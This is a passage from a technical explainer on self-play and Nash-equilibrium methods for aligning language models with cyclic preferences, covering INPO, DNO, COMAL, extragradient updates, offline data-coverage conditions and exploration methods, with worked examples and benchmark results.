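With η = 1, a response with a win rate of 0.8 therefore has a target log-probability change of 0.3. Subtracting ½ replaces the normalising constant Z, which is a good approximation when the steps are small.

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) avoids estimating win rates. It uses the IPO loss on pairs from the current policy, with the mixture m in place of the reference policy:

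[log(π_new(y⁺)/m(y⁺)) − log(π_new(y⁻)/m(y⁻)) − η/2]².

The minimum is exactly the update for regularised self-play, which follows from IPO's closed-form solution. The judge only has to pick the winner of each pair, because averaging over many pairs implicitly accounts for the win rates.

Direct Nash optimisation (DNO), from Rosset and colleagues, uses a loss closer to DPO's. For two responses y and y′, let h be the change in log-probability from the previous policy to the new one for y, minus the same change for y′. DNO fits the predicted probability σ(τh) to the target σ(w(y) − w(y′)) by minimising their cross-entropy. Because the win rates w(y) and w(y′) lie between 0 and 1, the target lies between about 0.27 and 0.73.

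Rosset and colleagues prove that the ideal update beats the previous policy with probability at least ½ + τ KL(π_new ‖ π), which they call monotonic improvement. This guarantee holds in every round of the circling example, even though the policy there eventually loses to versions from several rounds earlier. The proof of convergence to the Nash policy applies only to the average policy.

### What DNO's results can show

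The practical version of DNO simplifies the method considerably. For each prompt, the seven-billion-parameter model writes five responses and GPT-4-Turbo writes a sixth. GPT-4-Turbo then reads all six together and scores each on a six-point scale. The researchers keep pairs in which the better response scores at least 5 and the other is usually at least two points lower. They train the model on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the previous policy as the reference.

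Training used the prompts of the UltraFeedback dataset in three separate parts, one for each round. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo is both the opponent and the judge, the results were as follows:

| Training | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Offline DPO, four passes | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| DNO's pairs from all rounds, shuffled, one pass from the start | 18.3% | 18.6% |
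| DNO, three rounds | 25.0% | 22.6% |

With about ten times as many prompts and six rounds, DNO reached 34.4%, or 33.1% after adjustment for length.

The comparison with the shuffled pairs suggests that much of the gain comes from training on responses while they are fresh, as in other experiments with on-policy data. The gain cannot come from handling cycles, because each response to a prompt has one score and the response with the higher score always wins, so the labels for a prompt cannot form a cycle. A reward model could in principle fit the direction of every label.

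The evaluation also favours a model that has learned the judge's particular preferences, because GPT-4-Turbo supplied example responses, scored the training data and judged the final test. Adjusting for response length removes about half of DNO's 6.8-point lead over offline DPO. After three rounds of DNO, average accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests had risen, but accuracy on school mathematics had fallen from 63.5% to 54.2%.

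### Reaching the unregularised Nash policy

Nash-MD converges to a policy that depends on the KL penalty, and an opponent further from the reference policy may still beat it more than half the time. Lowering τ_game reduces this problem but weakens the regularization that makes the method converge.

COMAL deals with this by solving a series of regularised games, in which the regularised Nash policy of each game becomes the reference for the next. In the three-response example with τ_game = 0.1 and an even starting reference, the divergence of the true Nash policy from the current one falls from 0.143 to 0.061, then to 0.027 and 0.014.

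Moving the reference causes no oscillation in COMAL, although it always does in the repeated IPO rounds with α = 1, which score responses against the old policy. COMAL's solution has to score well against itself, so the win rates already reflect the change of policy. However, every outer round contains a complete training problem, which a method such as INPO or Nash-MD can solve only approximately.

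Extragradient methods approximate the same correction with one extra step. They first make a trial update,

π_trial(y) = π(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π)) / Z,

and then go back to the original policy and update it with the win rates against the trial policy:

π_new(y) = π(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_trial)) / Z.

The trial update shows where the policy's circling is heading, so the second update can move the policy inwards. In the three-response example, deviations from the Nash policy shrink if they are small and the step size is below about 9.4, so the step of 10 used earlier would be too large. At η = 5, they shrink by about 11% per round. Munos and colleagues note that researchers had already proved convergence of the latest policy for methods of this kind in other games. Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) adapts the idea to language models and includes a KL penalty.

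These calculations use exact win rates for all three responses. Training a language model involves estimating win rates from a few samples, and each parameter update changes the probabilities of many responses at once. A guarantee for exact updates doesn't account for either effect.

### Separating the effect of cycles

An experiment can show a benefit from handling cyclic preferences only if its judge can produce them. A reward model that turns scores into preferences cannot, because it ranks all responses by score. The highest-scoring response beats every other, so the Nash policy always gives it, and self-play has the same target as reward maximisation. Self-play may still work better, for instance because win rates cannot exceed 1 and so limit the effect of extreme scores, but that advantage does not come from handling cycles.

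Repeated training with a reward model can also come close to self-play. If developers refit the reward model in each round on pairs from the current policy, its scores rank responses by their win rate against that policy, which is the reward that self-play uses. Swamy and colleagues therefore suggest that DPO or ordinary RLHF may find the Nash policy on average if the policy is updated often on new on-policy pairs. Rosset and colleagues also say that carefully designed repeated DPO could approach it. A comparison between self-play and offline DPO thus doesn't separate the effect of the Nash objective from the effect of fresh samples.

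A more informative experiment would use prompts for which repeated human labels had confirmed a preference cycle. It would train one policy with a pairwise preference model and another with a reward model refitted in each round, using the same number of fresh samples and labels for both. Repeating the comparison on matched prompts without cycles would show how much of any advantage was due to something other than the cycles.

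The evaluation would also need several opponents. Testing against a fixed opponent, such as GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval, gives only one win rate, whereas the Nash policy's advantage is in its worst result against any opponent. Researchers could train new policies to beat each finished model and report the highest win rate they reach. This would measure the property self-play is meant to provide, but it would give only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might exist.

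## What a fixed dataset must contain when preferences are cyclic

Self-play requires knowing how often each response beats the others. A live judge can compare any pair that comes up, but a developer with a fixed dataset has to infer the missing preferences from the recorded ones. Without transitivity, even a dataset that includes every response and has unlimited labels may not determine which policy is best.

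### Two worlds that fit the same data

The earlier dataset compares A with B and B with C equally often, but never A with C. Two sets of preferences fit its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 perfectly. One is the cyclic three-response example, in which C beats A with probability 0.7. The other is transitive and follows the Bradley–Terry model, so A beats C with probability 0.93.

The Nash policy for the cyclic world gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The Nash policy for the transitive world always gives A. Each does badly in the other world:

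| Policy | Best opponent's win rate in the cyclic world | Best opponent's win rate in the transitive world |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70% | 50% |
| A 1/7, B 2/7, C 4/7 | 50% | 86% |
| A 5/7, B 2/7 | 61% | 61% |

No policy can keep the best opponent below 61% in both worlds. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that a policy gives A, B and C. In the cyclic world, an opponent that always gives C beats it with probability 0.5 + (0.2a − 0.1b). In the transitive world, an opponent that always gives A beats it with probability 0.5 + (0.4b + 0.43c). Because a + b + c = 1,

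4(0.2a − 0.1b) + 3(0.4b + 0.43c) = 0.8 + 0.49c ≥ 0.8.

If both terms in brackets were below 0.8/7, or 0.114, the total would be below 0.8. The policy's exploitability is therefore at least 0.114 in one of the two worlds. More labels on the recorded pairs don't help, because any set of labels is equally likely in both worlds.

Weak transitivity alone would solve the problem. A would then beat C at least half the time, so always giving A would be a Nash policy.

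The dataset represents each response well but lacks one of the pairings, and the usual measure of coverage does not reflect that gap. A quarter of the recorded responses are A, half are B and a quarter are C, so the single-policy coverage coefficient for the cyclic world's Nash policy is only 1.55, where 1 is perfect.

### Covering the target's rivals

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, identify what such a dataset lacks. They study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and they ask which fixed datasets allow a learner to find a Nash equilibrium. Their main counterexample has one player choosing a row to maximise the payoff and the other choosing a column to minimise it:

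| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The data cover every combination except a₂ with b₁. The equilibrium is a₁ with b₁ if the missing payoff is 0, and a₂ with b₂ if it is 1. Both pairs appear in the data, but the data don't determine which is the equilibrium. Whatever strategies the learner returns, the players' possible gains from switching add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

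Cui and Du therefore require unilateral coverage. The data must represent the target strategy paired with every strategy the other player might use. In a preference game, write ν(y, y′) for the probability that a record shows y first and y′ second, with the order chosen at random. For a target policy π*, the coverage coefficient is then

C_uni = max π*(y)/ν(y, y′), over all pairs of different responses.

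With equal numbers of all three pairs, the coefficient for the cyclic world's Nash policy is 3.4. Without the A–C pair, it is infinite.

Unilateral coverage doesn't always require every pair. If one of nine responses beats all the others, the eight pairs that include it are enough to identify it as the Condorcet winner. If the Nash policy mixes three of the nine, the data must contain the 21 of 36 pairs that include at least one of those three. Any eight pairs that link all the responses would be enough under the Bradley–Terry model, but without it the eight pairs must all include the winner, and the developer doesn't know in advance which response that is.

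Cui and Du prove that omitting even one of the target's rivals can make learning impossible in the worst case. They give a pessimistic algorithm that succeeds under unilateral coverage. For a one-step game, its error is roughly proportional to √(C_uni × k²/n), where k is the number of actions per player and n is the number of records. A language model has far too many possible responses for this bound to be useful.

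Their counterexample isn't a preference game, because swapping the players doesn't reverse the result. Huang and colleagues, who developed χPO, prove a similar impossibility for preferences. The reference policy generates both responses in each pair, and the learner knows that one of two preference models is true. The data cover a Nash policy with a probability ratio of at most 2. Even so, no matter how many comparisons the data contain, the learned policy has an average exploitability of at least 1/32 in one of the two cases.

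A simpler example shows why a missing response matters. Suppose the reference policy gives X and Y equally often and never gives Z, and that X and Y tie. If Z always beats X and ties with Y, then always giving Y is a Nash policy. If Z instead always beats Y and ties with X, then always giving X is a Nash policy. Both policies have a coverage coefficient of 2, but the data can't show which case holds because they never include Z. For any mixture of X and Y, Z wins at least 75% of the time in at least one of the two cases.

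With transitive preferences, a single-policy guarantee can ignore Z. A Nash policy has to withstand every opponent, including those outside the data.

Huang and colleagues also propose an iterative version of χPO for general preferences. It fits a pairwise preference model to the dataset and then improves the policy through self-play. They describe the coverage it needs as stronger than single-policy coverage but much weaker than unilateral coverage. Their impossibility result implies that some datasets fail this condition even though they cover the target well.

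For text, unilateral coverage is very hard to achieve if it must hold for each exact response. When the reference policy generates both responses independently, ν(y, y′) is π_ref(y) × π_ref(y′). The coefficient then grows with 1/π_ref(y′) for the rarest rival y′, so keeping it small essentially requires global coverage, which no text dataset can provide. For a guarantee to be useful, the learner must be able to generalise from the rivals in the data to similar ones.

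### A cautious choice among preference models

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* does this by assuming that the true preferences belong to a known set of N pairwise preference models. Its offline algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the model that best fits the labels.
2. Keep every model whose predictions on the recorded pairs are close to those of the best fit. The squared differences may add up to at most log(N/δ), where δ is the accepted risk of failure.
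3. For each policy, find its lowest payoff across all the remaining models and all rival policies, including the KL penalties on both sides. Return the policy whose lowest payoff is highest.

With no KL penalty and only the two worlds as candidates, the algorithm gives A 5/7 of the time and B 2/7, which is the last policy in the earlier table. If the candidates allow any probability for the missing pair, it gives A and B equally often. The best opponent then wins at most 70% of the time, whatever the true preference between A and C. In the actual three-response example, the best opponent wins exactly 70% of the time, both against this equal mix and against a policy that always gives A. The equal mix does better only in the worst case, where C always beats A and a policy that always gives A could lose every comparison.

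The regularised Nash policy has a payoff of ½ against its best rival. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of this by at most

4√(2 log(N/δ) × C/n).

The coefficient C measures unilateral coverage through the preference models. Each model and rival policy gives a ratio. The numerator is the squared difference between the model's and the best fit's estimates of how often the target beats the rival, and the denominator is their average squared difference on the recorded pairs. C is the largest of these ratios. A rival's responses can therefore be absent from the data if the models that agree on the recorded pairs also agree about that rival. In the two-worlds example, the models agree on the data but disagree about A and C, so the coefficient is infinite.

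With a million candidate models and a 5% risk of failure, the bound reaches 0.05 after about 215,000 comparisons if C = 1 and about 2.2 million if C = 10. The third step also requires a difficult search over policies, rivals and models. The paper's language-model experiments test only an online algorithm.

The paper argues that real datasets probably lack good enough coverage. In one check, it treated a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model as the source of responses for training a two-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence between the two models averaged 456.4 over 15,000 prompts, which corresponds to a typical probability ratio of about 10^198. The paper concludes that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios".

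This evidence is indirect because the measurement concerns the probability of exact responses, whereas the paper's coefficient depends on how much the preference models disagree. A preference model can reliably judge answers from two models even if they word them differently. The check does show that coverage of exact text is hopeless when a different model wrote the responses, so any guarantee has to rely on the preference model generalising well.

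### Doing without explicit pessimism

In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) drop the set of plausible models. Their algorithm fits one preference model by least squares and returns the regularised Nash policy for that model. They prove that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The faster rate comes from the KL penalty. Let e be the largest error in the fitted win rates between the true regularised Nash policy and any response. Zhang and colleagues first show that the learned policy's probabilities differ from the true ones by an amount proportional to e/τ. Errors about other pairings cancel, because overstating one player's chance of winning understates the other's by the same amount. The KL penalty also makes the payoff curve smoothly around its best value, so a small change in the policy costs an amount proportional to the square of that change.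 The players' combined possible gain from switching is therefore at most

(2/τ + 10/τ³)e².

Under unilateral coverage, the average of e² shrinks in proportion to C_uni/n, which gives the 1/n rate. The coefficient again depends on how much preference models that make the same predictions on the data can differ elsewhere.

This bound weakens quickly as τ falls. With e = 0.01, it is 0.0012 at τ = 1 but about 1 at τ = 0.1, which guarantees almost nothing. If C_uni is 1 and the other constants are equal, the new bound falls below 1/√n after four comparisons at τ = 1, about a million at τ = 0.1 and about a trillion at τ = 0.01. The pessimistic method may therefore have the better guarantee when the penalty is weak.

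The result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' argument that the KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. Zhang and colleagues keep τ fixed and measure error in a game that also penalizes rivals for moving away from the reference policy. They don't show that the learned policy withstands rivals without that penalty.

They also replace the exact Nash calculation with regularised self-play on the fitted model. After T rounds, this adds an error of at most order 1/(τ√T), and the guarantee applies to the last policy.

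Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, extend the approach to games with m players, where one player's gain needn't be another's loss. They also replace unilateral coverage, which is circular in practice because checking it requires knowing the Nash policy that the learner is trying to find. They instead require the data to cover every choice by one player while the others follow the reference policy, which the developer already has.

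This introduces a factor of e^(m/τ), because the penalty lets each player raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e^(1/τ). With two players (m = 2), the total factor is 7.4 at τ = 1 and about 485 million at τ = 0.1. The condition still includes rivals that always give one particular response, so if the reference policy generated all the data, the coefficient is at least as large as the number of possible responses.

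Finding a Nash equilibrium can be computationally intractable when the players' goals aren't directly opposed. Chen and Zhang therefore give a second algorithm, which finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan that no player would gain by abandoning before learning its own part. Because the players' choices can depend on one another, the errors no longer cancel, and the rate returns to 1/√n.

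| Method | What the data must cover | Error from limited data | Explicit factor from τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious choice among models | Regularised Nash policy against every rival | 1/√n | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Regularised Nash policy against every rival | 1/n | 1/τ + 1/τ³ |
| Chen and Zhang, Nash equilibrium | Reference policy against every rival | 1/n | e^(m/τ)/τ |
| Chen and Zhang, coarse correlated equilibrium | Reference policy against every rival | 1/√n | e^(m/(2τ)) |

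Neither of the 2026 papers tests its algorithms on a language model. None of the methods in the table can recover the missing A–C preference. When both worlds are candidates, they fit the data equally well, so least squares cannot distinguish between them.

### Which pairs to collect next

A few new labels can resolve an ambiguity that would remain with any number of old ones. In the two-worlds example, suppose the developer collects ten comparisons of A with C and accepts the transitive world if A wins at least seven. This rule identifies the right world about 99% of the time.

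The online algorithm in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* searches for such pairs. In each round, the "main agent" is the regularised Nash policy for the preference model that best fits the data so far. The algorithm chooses a second policy, the "enhancer", whose result against the main agent is most uncertain. It measures uncertainty by how much the candidate preference models disagree about that matchup, relative to their disagreement on the pairs already collected. Each new pair contains one response from each policy.

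If the first fit follows the Bradley–Terry model and τ is small, the main agent almost always gives A. The candidate models agree on how A compares with B but not on how A compares with C, so the enhancer gives C. The next batch then consists almost entirely of comparisons between A and C, the missing pair.

This process removes the need to assume good coverage. Once the remaining candidate models nearly agree about even the most uncertain rival, the learner's predictions about all the other rivals are also accurate. The number of rounds depends on the eluder coefficient, which measures how many times new matchups can contradict the learner's predictions. With a coefficient of 10, a million candidate models, a 5% risk of failure and a target error of 0.05, the theorem requires 20 rounds of about three million comparisons each.

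Sampling both responses from the current policy can miss the important pair, A and C. Suppose the learner starts from an even reference policy, computes its regularised Nash policy as if it were in the transitive world, and samples 10,000 pairs from that policy. At τ = 0.1, about 250 of them compare A with C. At τ = 0.05, about four do, and at τ = 0.02 the chance that any given pair does is about one in a billion.

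Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that this problem can affect INPO, the self-play method that applies the IPO loss to pairs from the current policy. In their worst case, the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/τ. At τ = 0.01, about 900 million samples can still leave INPO far from the Nash policy with 95% probability. At τ = 0.1, the bound is too weak to rule out anything of practical interest.

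The proposed remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), pairs responses from earlier policies with responses from an explorer. The explorer favours responses on which the current policy could still differ greatly from an alternative, given the pairs collected so far. ENPO therefore measures uncertainty by comparing policies, without fitting a preference model. An extra loss term keeps each new policy close to its own recent samples so that exploration doesn't destabilise training.

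ENPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/τ, but its proof requires batches that grow with the cube of the round number, so the hundredth round alone needs about a million labels. A second version, BENPO, searches for the most uncertain response to each prompt. Its total error over T rounds grows only in proportion to log(T)/τ, but it has to fit a preference model and solve for a Nash policy in every round.

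Both approaches suggest comparing the current policy's responses with rivals whose chances of beating them are uncertain. Comparing two rivals with each other is less useful unless one of them might be part of the Nash policy. Random pairs from the current policy mostly repeat comparisons that the data already cover.

### Tests on language models

The experiments replace the enhancer with simpler ways of choosing rivals. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* trained Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, sampling four responses from the current policy and using a tournament to pick the best. This finds strong rivals but will almost always miss a response that the policy rarely gives. In the example at τ = 0.05, four samples would include C only 0.07% of the time.

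A pairwise preference model built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 supplied the labels. After three rounds, the online policy beat one trained by offline IPO 78% of the time, as measured by the same preference model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the online policy's win rate was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for offline IPO, 9.3% for offline DPO and 4.6% for the starting model.

The preference model could represent cycles, but the experiment didn't measure whether its labels contained any. The tournaments also used more comparisons per prompt than the offline runs, which used only one. The results therefore show the benefit of online training as a whole, but don't isolate the effect of the choice of rivals or of the Nash objective.

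Nan and colleagues tested DENPO, a cheaper version of ENPO that approximates the explorer, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. Each method trained for three rounds with 20,000 prompts per round. They compared DENPO with INPO at several step sizes and values of τ, and averaged the results over three training runs:

| Step size relative to the default | τ | AlpacaEval 2.0: INPO | AlpacaEval 2.0: DENPO | Arena-Hard: INPO | Arena-Hard: DENPO |
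|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 53.7% | 52.0% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 52.1% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 46.3% | 57.6% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 8 | 0.000625 | 30.2% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

The starting model scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 36.4% on Arena-Hard, another automated chat test. At the default setting, INPO did at least as well as DENPO. DENPO did better with larger steps, where INPO became unstable. DENPO's best AlpacaEval score was 4.6 points above INPO's best, but this could be due to either better exploration or the term that keeps the policy near its own samples.

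INPO's strong default result also suggests that the proof's worst case is not typical. INPO improved considerably in three rounds at τ = 0.0025, where the proof allows for problems that would need more than 10^40 samples.

The labels came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a Bradley–Terry reward model, so they could not form a cycle. The experiment therefore tests exploration and stability under transitive preferences, but not whether DENPO finds the missing comparison in a cycle.
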